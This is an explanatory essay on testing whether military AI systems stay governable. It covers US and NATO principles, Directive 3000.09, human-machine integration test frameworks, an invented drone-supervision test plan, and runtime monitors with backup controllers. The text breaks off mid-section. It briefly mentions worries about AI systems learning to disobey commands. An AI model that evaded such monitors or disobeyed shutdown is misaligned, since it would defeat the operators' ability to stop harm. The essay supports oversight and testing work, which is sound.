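# Human-machine integration testing and the governability of military AI systems

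## What governability means and how armed forces test a system

An AI system is governable if people can direct it, detect unintended behaviour, and disengage or deactivate it when such behaviour occurs. The United States adopted governability as a principle for military AI in 2020, and NATO followed in 2021. Human-machine integration testing is one way to find out whether a particular system is governable. Testers put the operator, the machine, the procedures and the training through a trial together. The Pentagon has a lot to test. It counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress. The uses the office examined included target recognition and agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps.

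An invented case shows what governing a system involves. A sergeant supervises an air-defence system at an airfield. Its software sorts radar tracks into friendly, unknown and hostile, and in automatic mode it fires interceptors at hostile drones unless she stops it. A friendly reconnaissance drone returns early, with a broken transponder and on an unplanned route. The software labels it hostile and assigns an interceptor. The sergeant has eleven other tracks on her screen, and someone is talking to her on the radio.

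For the sergeant to govern the system at that moment, five things must happen in order. She must notice the new label, understand that it is wrong, decide to intervene against a system that has been right all week, and give the command through whatever menu or switch the designers provided. The machine must then carry it out. She can either disengage the system or deactivate it. Disengaging stops what the system is doing but leaves it switched on, and here would mean cancelling one interceptor. Deactivating switches the system off or removes its ability to act, which leaves the airfield exposed if any of the other eleven tracks is a real attack.

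All five steps have to fit inside the intervention window, the time between the first detectable sign of misbehaviour and the last moment when anyone can prevent its effect. If the window is 12 seconds and the sergeant needs 8 to notice the problem and 5 to understand it, she will be too late even with a perfect off switch. Small weaknesses also add up. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 77% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a crowded screen slows both noticing and understanding, and jamming can both hide a drone's identity and block the command. Testers therefore cannot calculate the chain's success rate by multiplying the rates they measured for each step separately.

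### Three wordings of the promise

The official American text on governability is the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020. It commits the department to engineering AI capabilities with the ability to notice and avoid effects that nobody intended, and with a way to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehave. The principle covers both combat and non-combat uses.

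The sentence doesn't specify who must disengage the system. A tester could satisfy it without involving an operator, by provoking faults and showing that a stop mechanism works, whether it is a red button or a piece of software. In the sergeant's case, such a test would cover the last link of the chain and perhaps the one before it. Two neighbouring principles, on responsibility and traceability, concern people's judgment and their understanding of the technology, but neither relates these to the moment when someone has to stop a system.

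An earlier version did specify who or what would shut a system down. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the defense secretary and drew heavily on the technology industry, recommended the principles in October 2019. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the Board's draft called for systems able to "disengage or deactivate" others that misbehave. Some members thought this left too much to chance, so the Board changed the text to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, the phrase was a compromise in a dispute over whether to require explicitly that humans have a way to stop a system. The Pentagon then dropped the phrase, returning to something close to the wording those members had objected to. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's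 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and maintained that the Board's intent had survived.

Automated disengagement alone would satisfy even the Board's phrase, because of its "or". The phrase is useful in testing because testers have to choose how the system will be stopped. If a person is to stop it, the trial needs people, and if a separate component is to do it, the trial has to feed that component the faults it should catch. Board members had both methods in mind. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, the engineer Danny Hillis asks for a switch that works automatically or by hand, and Milo Medin of Google describes dedicated hardware that supervises the software. A component that does this is called a runtime monitor.

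In a footnote to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board considered whether to go further and require that people be able to disable an AI system completely. It objected that the armed forces may already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, so a higher standard for AI could constrain the Department of Defense. It also called worries about systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable". On this reading, a weapon with a point of no return can still be governable, and the tester's job includes finding that point.

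NATO's 2021 AI strategy makes "appropriate human-machine interaction" part of the governability principle itself. The principle also requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to take steps against a misbehaving system. Disengagement and deactivation are only examples of such steps, so restricting a system to fewer targets might also count. The NATO text is therefore looser than the American one about the remedy, but it is stricter about the operator's interaction with the system, which testers can show to be appropriate only by watching people use it.

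None of the three wordings contains a number, whether for response time, the tolerable rate of missed faults, or workload. NATO (2020) had already observed that a principle of governability may imply specific design requirements, but a test has no pass mark until someone writes those requirements.

### In, on and out of the loop

What the operator must do in a test depends on how the designers have arranged control. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to initiate or approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person, such as the sergeant, monitors it and can intervene in real time. Engineers also call this supervisory control. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes once the system is running, and control consists of limits that people set beforehand.

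A system that requires human approval is not necessarily governable. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) cites a US delegation's argument at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgment. Testers of an in-the-loop system therefore have to include some bad recommendations and count how many the operators refuse.

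Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list several limits of live supervision from their work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Enemy action or the environment can cut communications, a condition known as lost link. Point defence against incoming missiles may need a faster response than a person can give. One operator may have more systems to watch or more information to process than anyone could manage. In such cases, prior control may be the only option. A commander decides where and when to use the system and sets its boundaries and abort criteria before it starts. Testers then check whether the people who set these limits could predict what the system would do within them, and whether the system stays within them.

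Boardman and McNeish also report a NATO research group's working description of human control, which fits all three arrangements. Under this description, humans have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence a system so that it produces a desired effect or does not produce an undesired one. The description has six dimensions: the person's freedom of choice, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Because all six are matters of degree, they suit measurement better than the yes-or-no "ability" in the official principles.

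The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the doctrine is a good guide to the future, how well people monitor these systems will come to matter more than how well they approve individual actions.

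### Developmental, operational and integration tests

Armed forces have long tested equipment in two stages. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes them for the US Air Force. Developmental testing runs throughout design and engineering and checks components, subsystems and their integration against technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing measures whether the system can accomplish its mission when representative personnel use it in conditions as close as possible to combat. The Air Force has traditionally kept the two stages separate. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing and then to the units.

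The Academies' committee concluded that this division does not work for AI. Development has no single end point, because models are repeatedly trained, evaluated and retrained as conditions change. Once deployed, they are certain to meet situations that their training data did not contain.

Software developers also tend to test a model alone, running it on stored examples and counting its errors. For the airfield system, such a test might show that the software labels 98 out of 100 drones correctly. That result is useful, but it doesn't show what the sergeant does about the two drones the software mislabels.

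In an integration test, testers deliberately make the system apply a wrong label while the operator is busy. They record whether the operator notices, how long each step takes, which control the operator reaches for and what the system does next. They repeat the trial with other operators, heavier traffic, less training and a worse radio link. The weakness they find may be in the screen layout or the unit's standing orders, and fixing it may not require changing the model. Testers can do this during design, with a mock-up and a few operators, or in the field, with ordinary crews. US documents call this human-systems integration (HSI) test and evaluation.

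### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American principles come with testing rules for weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June 2026, according to a letter from Senator Gallego (2026). The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. An unarmed surveillance drone or a planning tool is therefore subject to the governable principle but not to these rules.

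The directive classifies weapons by what they can do after activation. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", the closest the text comes to defining an intervention window. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The word "intended" makes this classification depend on the weapon's planned use, whatever else its software could do. These categories have not ended disagreement over terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

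Designers must build all these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The glossary does not define "appropriate levels". Firlej and Taeihagh, writing about the 2012 version, which used the same phrase, explain that it refers to judgment rather than "control" because American officials thought "control" could suggest a mere tool, dependent on constant human input. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon into a well-understood area may have exercised all the judgment required, even if the weapon cannot be recalled.

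The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing for every weapon within its scope, and this testing must account for adversaries who adapt and for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The definition of "failure" includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, degraded communications and jamming as well as software faults, so testers cannot dismiss a missed warning as the operator's mistake.

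One rule deals directly with misbehaviour by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Firlej and Taeihagh class this as direct control, in contrast to the control through design and testing that makes up most of the directive. Getting operator input requires a working link and an operator with time to answer, so if the link is lost, the weapon can only end the engagement. Both responses also depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. The airfield system would have detected nothing wrong, because it had labelled its target a hostile drone and was firing within the permitted area and time.

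Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" operators and commanders to exercise human judgment, which is the closest the directive comes to requiring an integration test. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend manned installations against time-critical attacks by engaging objects and not people. The sergeant's system fits the second exemption but would still have to pass the ordinary tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

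An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and leaves older documents unchanged. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, so newer official papers may use either term for the same systems.

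There are four competing views on how to show that a system is governable. Some people think the operator and machine should be tested together, and others think engineers should build limits and a shut-off into the machine. Sceptics argue that no test can show human control, while advocates of speed would field systems early and learn from their use. The four groups disagree about whether the operator gets the information needed to govern the system, whether the operator has time to step in, whether disengaging or deactivating the system works and is safe, and whether test results still hold once the system is in use.

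## The case for testing operator and machine together

The sergeant at the airfield and her software could each pass a separate test and still fail together. She may know her standing orders by heart, and the software may cancel an interceptor within half a second of a command. But if the screen shows the mislabelled drone in the same red as the real threats, she never gives the command. People who favour joint testing conclude that governability is a property of the operator and machine together, not of either alone, so testers can assess it only by having the two work on the same task.

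*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) records a session at that year's Seoul summit on military AI. It argues that the "system" under test should include the people whose actions affect its performance, as well as the algorithm and the platform. One practical reason, according to David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is that many military designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether that assumption holds. They also tend to overlook cases in which a person overrules a machine that was right.

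Helmer and colleagues compare two machines. One is 95% reliable, but its operator struggles to make up for its failures. The other is only 90% reliable, but operator and machine work well together. The first may turn out to be much the less reliable in use. A little arithmetic with invented rates shows how. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the operator catches, and *o* the share of correct decisions that the operator wrongly overrules. Then

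error rate of the pair = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose one machine errs in 5% of cases, and its confusing display leads the operator to catch only a fifth of the errors and overrule 2% of the correct decisions. Together they are wrong 5.9% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. A second machine errs in 10% of cases, but its operator catches 70% of the errors and overrules only 0.5% of the correct decisions, so that pair is wrong about 3.5% of the time. A test on stored examples measures only the machine's own error rate. How often the operator catches errors or overrules correct decisions depends on the display, the training and the workload. It probably also depends on the machine's error rate, since people tend to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails.

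A model can score well in testing even if people cannot use the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical chemical-attack detector whose contract rewards a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms increase. The contractor meets the specification, but the false alarms may make the device unusable on a mission.

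In the same guidebook, the department describes making a system's planned use satisfy the governable principle as "primarily a human-machine integration testing activity". It names two essential elements, the flow of information and the practicality of human control under realistic conditions. Testers should identify and diagnose undesired behaviour, estimate the system's potential for it, evaluate how people and AI work together, and assess the means of disengaging or deactivating the system. The department also expects safety authorities to want evidence that operational personnel can identify and promptly stop harmful behaviour before those personnel take part in an operational test. Such evidence can come only from developmental testing, so a programme that leaves operators out until the end will not have it in time for that review.

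On this argument, a joint test is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. AI testing typically relies on massive numbers of trials, but Helmer and colleagues observe that most programmes can get tens of participants at best. Helmer also saw no validated way to simulate the participants. A few dozen operators will not encounter the software's rarest errors during a trial, so testers have to find those errors by other means and then present them to the operators.

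### The framework and its 13 concepts

In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office turned this argument into a method by issuing a framework for human-systems integration testing. The office's *Testing and Evaluation* page still lists it alongside frameworks for testing models, systems integration and operations.

The framework follows the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the American airman John Boyd's description of combat decisions, which many officers already know. A person observes a situation, orients by working out what the observations mean, decides, acts, and then observes the result. The office chose the loop because most questions about operators concern performance at one or more of these stages. AI complicates the analysis because the machine can go through every stage itself. The sergeant's software observes radar tracks and acts on them, while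 she runs her own loop, in which the software is one of the things she has to observe.

The office sorts 13 concepts under the stages of the loop and pairs each group with one of the Pentagon's ethical principles. It pairs observing and orienting with traceability, which requires personnel to understand the technology; deciding with responsibility, which requires judgment and care; and acting with governability. The table lists the concepts and the work each creates for testers, as summarised in the Department of Defense's AI guidebook.

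| Stage and principle | Concept | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient (traceable) | Mental models | Find out how operators think the system works, and whether they can predict its behaviour |
| | Boundary awareness | Check whether operators know the system's limitations |
| | Situation awareness | Measure it by more than operators' own reports |
| | Information quality: objectivity | Compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information with what operators need |
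| | Information quality: utility | Check whether the information helps operators complete their tasks |
| | Information quality: interpretability | Check whether operators understand it during realistic spikes in workload |
| | Explainable AI | State which definition of explanation applies, and measure the effect on decisions and the mission |
| Decide (responsible) | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
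| | Emergence | Pay for unscripted trials and follow up any unexpected behaviour |
| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits |
| Act (governable) | Function allocation | Require the programme to submit a written allocation for evaluation |
| | Usability | Examine individual parts during development and the whole in operational tests |
| | Training quality | Assess it on representative personnel |

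A mental model is the operator's idea of how the machine works. If the sergeant thinks the software relies on transponder codes, she will expect it to have trouble with a drone whose transponder is broken. If she thinks it also checks flight plans, she may trust the hostile label, because she assumes a friendly drone would be on the schedule. Emergence means behaviour that nobody could readily predict from knowledge of the parts. In a joint test the operator is one of the parts, so emergence includes habits that crews develop in response to the software.

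The pairing with principles would mislead a programme that tested only the last three concepts and declared its system governable. Those "act" concepts cover only an operator's attempt to respond to a problem they have already understood. The governability principle also covers detecting unintended consequences, so the evidence has to come from all three groups.

### Function allocation, usability and training

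A function allocation is a written assignment of each task to a person or a machine, stating who has the authority to do it, who is responsible for it and who is able to do it. In the framework's example, an operator must end engagements that the machine runs. Several claims in that assignment could be false. The operator may need a superior's consent to end an engagement, in which case she lacks the authority. Or she may have the authority but be unable to use it, because the screen doesn't show which of the listed targets the machine is engaging, or because the stop command arrives after the engagement is over.

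Reviewers can catch some of these mismatches on paper. An operator who is responsible for ending engagements but cannot see them will take the blame for an outcome that the design made unavoidable. An operator who is able to intervene but not authorised to may lose the chance while asking for permission. The Department of Defense says in its AI guidebook that testers can often assess a proposed way of using a system before anyone has chosen a machine-learning design. At that stage, changing who does what requires little more than rewriting a document.

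The AI office wants programmes to submit the allocation as part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. "The operator ends engagements" then becomes a claim that needs evidence, and a trial in which operators fail to end engagements counts against it. Programmes may find even the first draft hard to write. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers often build autonomous capabilities without a robust internal logic for sharing authority, responsibility and accountability with people.

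Some allocations of work between operator and machine change during a mission. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area together. They may share the area or split it, and the split may shift as events unfold. The allocation has to state which of them may move the dividing line. Testers have to watch what happens when the line moves, because each may briefly leave the same patch of ground to the other.

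The framework defines usability as a tool's fitness for a task, which combines usefulness with ease of use. A large red button that halts every interceptor is easy to use, but it is of little use to a sergeant who wants to cancel one interceptor and keep the rest. A command that cancels a single interceptor is useful to her, but if it is three menus down, she may not reach it in time. Testers examine such controls one by one during development. In operational tests, they judge the whole workplace, including the radio and the neighbouring systems that compete for her attention.

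When a machine acts by itself, testers must also compare its actions with what the operator intended. Suppose the sergeant tells the software to ignore a track, meaning that it should not fire on it, but the software removes the track from her screen and keeps the interceptor assigned to it. The command log would show that the software accepted her instruction, so testers would find the failure only by comparing what the software did with what she meant.

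Training belongs in the test because a design that works after six months of coaching may be ungovernable for soldiers who attend a five-day course. Under the framework, testers should assess training on representative personnel and avoid engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. Results from such people overstate what ordinary units can do. An engineer, for example, may know that one radar mislabels slow targets and watch for the error without a prompt from the display. Experts can still serve as a comparison group. If they handle a fault that ordinary crews miss, the course is a likely cause, and if both groups miss it, the designers should probably examine the display.

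### Tying three kinds of evidence to one event

For each concept, the AI office lists three types of measurement: behavioural tests and benchmarks, surveys, and interviews with users. They are most useful when all three concern the same moment. Suppose testers insert a wrong label at 14:32. The log records when the sergeant opened the track, which control she used and when the machine responded. In a short survey at the end of the run, she reports how far she trusted the labels and how busy she felt. In an interview soon afterwards, she watches a replay of 14:32 and explains what she believed was happening.

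Testers cannot tell from the log alone why she acted. She may have cancelled the interceptor because she recognised the drone, or because she was short of interceptors and cancelled whichever one looked least urgent. Both reasons would produce the same timestamp, but only the first suggests that she would catch the next wrong label. The Department of Defense says more generally in its AI guidebook that test coverage is too sparse for testers to infer much about other conditions from a good outcome, or even a good decision, so they also need to know whether people and machines decided for valid reasons.

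Surveys can miss failures of oversight because an operator who missed a fault doesn't know it and may sincerely report that she was in full control. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that evaluating a human-machine team takes more than questionnaires about users' impressions. Interviews can uncover reasons that logs and rating scales don't record, but people's memories change to fit what they learn afterward, and a dozen thoughtful accounts can't establish how often a problem occurs.

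Testers can use the measures together to decide what to fix. If an operator missed a wrong label, reported high trust and said on replay that the software "never gets those wrong", the testers have found misplaced reliance, which training or a better display of uncertainty might reduce. Another operator may have missed the same label while reporting a very heavy workload, and a third may have spotted it at once but failed to find the cancel command. A table of missed faults would show all three cases as the same, though they call for different remedies.

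The set of measures is incomplete, as the AI office acknowledges. Several concepts need new survey scales, and there are no off-the-shelf measurements for explainable AI or emergence. Testers can still record whether operators decide better with an explanation than without one. But each programme will probably devise its own method, so a commander comparing two systems will find it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the systems or the questionnaires.

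There may also be some resistance to measuring people at all. At the Seoul session that Helmer and colleagues describe, about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing. Most participants agreed that human-centred testing means trying AI systems with operators in their intended setting, but more rejected than accepted the idea that it includes measuring human performance. One possible reason is a fear that commanders will use the results to grade individuals. But a trial that puts operators at the controls and measures only the machine cannot supply the catch rate this approach depends on.

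### Free play, and trials before and after fielding

In a scripted trial, testers decide beforehand what every participant will do and when each fault will appear. They can therefore give thirty operators the same problem, but the trial only covers problems that somebody anticipated. For this reason, the framework calls for programmes to budget for free play, in which the operators and the opposing force pursue their aims, and the machines operate, without a script.

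Free play at the sergeant's airfield might show that crews silence an alarm during busy periods and forget to restore it, or that an attacker can keep the software occupied with cheap decoys. A finding from one unrepeatable afternoon shows that something can happen but gives little indication of how often. Under the framework, testers should follow it up, most obviously by rebuilding the situation as a scripted trial and running it with many crews. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense also wants testers to keep data on emergent behaviour throughout development, since a record of past surprises helps people refine both the design and the plan for using the system.

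The AI office wants operators involved early and often, starting with mock-ups of the interface. Helmer explained at Seoul that programmes traditionally test with people late in development, when changes are difficult to make. Testing a paper sketch can show that operators misread a symbol before a contractor has written the code for it. Later trials are still needed to show how operators respond on the fourth night of an exercise.

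Joint tests should continue after fielding, because the operators change and the software may drift. A unit could lose control of a system whose software had not changed because its experienced operators had moved on. The AI office observes that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, and it suggests evaluating both the system and its users in service. Fielded systems also begin to interact with one another, which may produce more emergent behaviour. Boardman argued at the Seoul session that testing must be repeated whenever the context of use or the environment changes, perhaps rapidly and in the theatre of operations.

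### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The two guidebooks of 2025 carry this approach into developmental testing. The February guidebook on AI-enabled systems adopts the framework's 13 concepts and adds advice on finding the errors that operators should face in tests. In it, the Department of Defense explains that machine-learning errors often follow no predictable statistical distribution, and that a tiny change in input can produce a very different output. Standard test designs measure performance at chosen points and assume that it varies smoothly between them, so they tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are. The department recommends separate searches for worst-case behaviour, in which each test's result guides the choice of the next. Software can run thousands of these searches in simulation, and testers can then present the worst cases to the few dozen operators available.

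The guidebook also proposes measures for the team as a unit, grouped under perspective, cooperation and resources. Perspective covers what the person believes to be true, what the machine represents as true, and where these differ. Cooperation covers how tasks and control shift between them. Resources include the machine's power and processing capacity and the person's attention. According to the department, testers have established ways to assess each teammate alone, but methods for assessing their interaction are incomplete, and the link between the teammates' resources and the team's effectiveness is relatively unstudied.

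When a person serves as the runtime monitor, the department wants testers to measure how quickly information reaches that person and to check that the monitoring still works when they are tired, bored or handling a high workload. These requirements give the human monitor a specification, as an electronic monitor would have.

The guidebook is less consistent on whether anyone can measure governability. The department writes that a properly designed test regime can "readily" address its essential elements, but concedes that quantifiable metrics for the ethical principles "are not well established". These statements may be compatible, since testers can readily observe whether operators stop a given fault in a given scenario but have no agreed number of stopped faults that would make the system governable. Comparing the system with people does not provide a clear standard either, because a requirement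 that it perform "as well as humans" does not specify whether it must match the best person or the average one, or whether it must do so at its peak or all the time.

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers military systems that act physically in the world. It excludes decision aids that do not, such as a program that only recommends targets, although the advice on AI-enabled systems still applies to them. The Department of Defense divides the tests by the operator's role. When a person must approve each action, testers focus on whether the interface conveys the machine's recommendation well enough for an informed decision. When a person supervises, testers assess how well the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and then how the person responds. When nobody intervenes, they check that the system works reliably within the commander's intent.

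One system may move between these arrangements in a single mission. The department asks for tests of the transitions and of what the system does when it relies on a person to intervene and nobody does. Both are valuable additions to the 2024 framework. Taken literally, however, the department's advice on supervised systems leaves a gap, because an operator who responds well to alerts may still miss a fault that triggers none, such as the wrong label on the friendly drone. Tests of supervision therefore need to include some faults that trigger no alert.

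The same guidebook describes failure path testing, which can supply many of the faults. Testers feed the system invalid inputs, cut its network connection, exhaust its memory or send it two commands at once, and see whether it fails in a controlled way. Software engineers usually run such tests by script. With an operator at the screen, testers can also learn whether the operator understands the error message they have to act on.

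The department acknowledges that its models and measures of teaming between people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Its methods also rest on the assumption that human responses are predictable and carry over from one setting to another, which may not hold under stress. The department says it keeps numbers out of policy because technology soon overtakes a fixed metric, and because people optimise for the measure itself once it becomes a target. This reasoning is sound for a directive that has to last a decade, but without a common standard each programme must set its own pass mark, often under pressure to field the system.

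None of this advice is compulsory. The 2024 framework does not bind programmes, and the September guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive". The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), by contrast, is a formal issuance that applies across the department to AI-enabled and autonomous systems bought through the defence acquisition system. Voluntary advice may not be enough to change habits. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) had already listed insufficient emphasis on human-systems integration among the shortcomings of AI testing in the US Air Force. At Seoul, Manoj Harjani of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University warned that the practices a military adopts will depend on which internal interest group wins the argument.

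### A test plan for a drone-supervision station

In an invented example, one operator in a vehicle behind the front supervises six unarmed reconnaissance drones. The software chooses their routes within an area the operator draws and labels the vehicles they detect. When it labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher, it sends the position to an artillery headquarters after 45 seconds unless the operator holds the report. The operator can disengage one drone, which then circles until it receives a new order, or deactivate the routing software, which sends all six home along a fixed path. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a real programme would derive its own from the mission.

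The testers begin with the draft function allocation, which makes the operator responsible for stopping misbehaviour but lets only the detachment commander, who sleeps in another vehicle at night, deactivate the system. The programme corrects this before the trial by giving the operator authority to deactivate it. The testers also use the allocation to derive claims for the assurance case, including that operators stop wrong reports in time and leave correct ones alone, and that a recall from the operator overrides any task from the software.

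The testers then run the software by itself on recorded and simulated flights, searching for its worst mistakes. It mislabels about one report in 50, and lorries carrying pipes cause errors most reliably. A unit that sends 500 reports a month would produce about 10 wrong ones. The artillery headquarters has its own checks and can tolerate one wrong report a month, so operators must stop at least nine of the ten. The testers set a slightly stricter requirement of 34 out of 36.

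For the trial, three ordinary units supply 24 operators, chosen by lot from those who have completed the standard course. Six instructors form a comparison group, and their results do not count towards a pass. Each of the 24 operators completes four one-hour sessions in a simulator. One session has an ordinary workload and no faults, so that operators cannot assume something is always wrong. The other three are a quiet night watch, an ordinary patrol, and a surge of traffic over a radio link that keeps dropping out. Each of these three contains two faults at times the operator cannot predict, which gives 144 faults in total, or 36 of each of four types.

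| Claim | Inserted fault | What testers record | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators stop wrong reports | The software labels a pipe lorry as a launcher, with high confidence | Time from label to hold; reason given on replay | At least 34 of 36 within 45 seconds, for a reason connected with the error |
| Operators leave correct reports alone | None | Share of correct reports that operators hold | No more than 3 in 100 |
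| Operators catch a straying drone | A corrupt boundary file sends a drone towards a civilian air corridor | Time from first deviation to disengagement; which drone the operator chose | All 36 before the drone reaches the corridor |
| Operators recognise stale video | A picture freezes while its status light stays green | First look, first action, and what the operator believed | At least 32 of 36 within two minutes |
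| The operator's recall prevails | The software assigns a new task just as the recall arrives | Command log and the drone's response; who the operator thought had control | All 36 |

The programme accepts no misses when the result could be a drone among airliners, but accepts four when the result is two minutes of stale video, because the first outcome is worse. The limit on held reports stops operators from passing by holding every report. Thirty-six events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and operators who meet the same fault twice add less information than new operators would, so the testers report the counts together with the percentages.

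After each session, the operators rate their workload and their trust in the labels, the routes and the video. They then watch replays of the faults and describe what they thought was happening. Suppose the logs show that they held 35 of the 36 wrong reports, which looks like a pass. During the replays, nine operators explain that they were holding everything to give the headquarters time because its queue was full. Only 26 holds were related to the error, so the claim fails. The designers separate the queue warning from the hold button, and the testers repeat the sessions with new operators.

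Two days of free play follow, with live drones, safety pilots and an opposing force that may jam, hide and deceive as it likes. The testers look for operators' habits. They might find that operators draw very large search areas to avoid prompts to approve extensions, which would make the boundary useless as a limit on the drones. If so, the testers write a scripted scenario based on the habit and add it to the table.

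Once the station is in service, each operator faces one unannounced fault in every monthly simulator session, and the unit sends the results to the test team. If operators stop fewer than nine in ten wrong reports over a quarter, the unit switches off automatic reporting and approves each report by hand until the cause is clear. A new software version, a redesigned screen or a shorter training course reopens every claim it could affect.

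## The case for building limits and shut-off into the machine

The operators at the drone station had 45 seconds to stop a wrong report. Many machines give their operators far less time, and if the link is lost, nobody can reach the machine. People who want safety built into the machine point to cases in which a supervisor did everything right and it made no difference.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, ordered him by radio to recover when the aircraft was at 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. During the third call, software on the student's aircraft predicted a crash, rolled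 the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The instructor completed four of the five steps of governing a system. He noticed the dive, understood it, decided to intervene and gave the command. The fifth step failed because the pilot who had to carry it out was unconscious. A drone with a jammed radio would not have responded either. On this view, when a machine can do irreversible harm faster than a person can follow, the machine must enforce its own limits, and the test should check that those limits hold.

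Few safety devices for AI can match the record of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the software in the Arizona case. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Limits built into the machine are also easier to test, because testers can run the monitoring software through thousands of simulated emergencies without recruiting operators.

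### How the limits work

The simplest limits concern area, time and target type. Before the sergeant's air-defence system launches an interceptor, its software could check that the target is inside a box around the airfield, that the time is within the hours the commander set, and that the target belongs to a permitted class. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area. Those two checks need only a position and a clock reading, and they work as long as nobody has spoofed the signals. The check on target type is weaker because it relies on the classifier, the component that was wrong about the friendly drone.

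Written rules often mix limits that software can check with limits that it can't. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists rules for a language model that directs devices at a military checkpoint. One rule forbids pursuing people outside the perimeter without authorisation, which software can check largely from positions. Another forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, which software can't check directly because no sensor measures intent.

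For machines that move, the usual mechanism is a runtime monitor paired with a backup controller. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, credits to work by Sha in 2001. It runs through the same cycle many times a second:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the machine's position, speed and other measurements, and predicts whether the backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits after that command.
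3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the backup controller takes over with a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as braking or levelling the wings.

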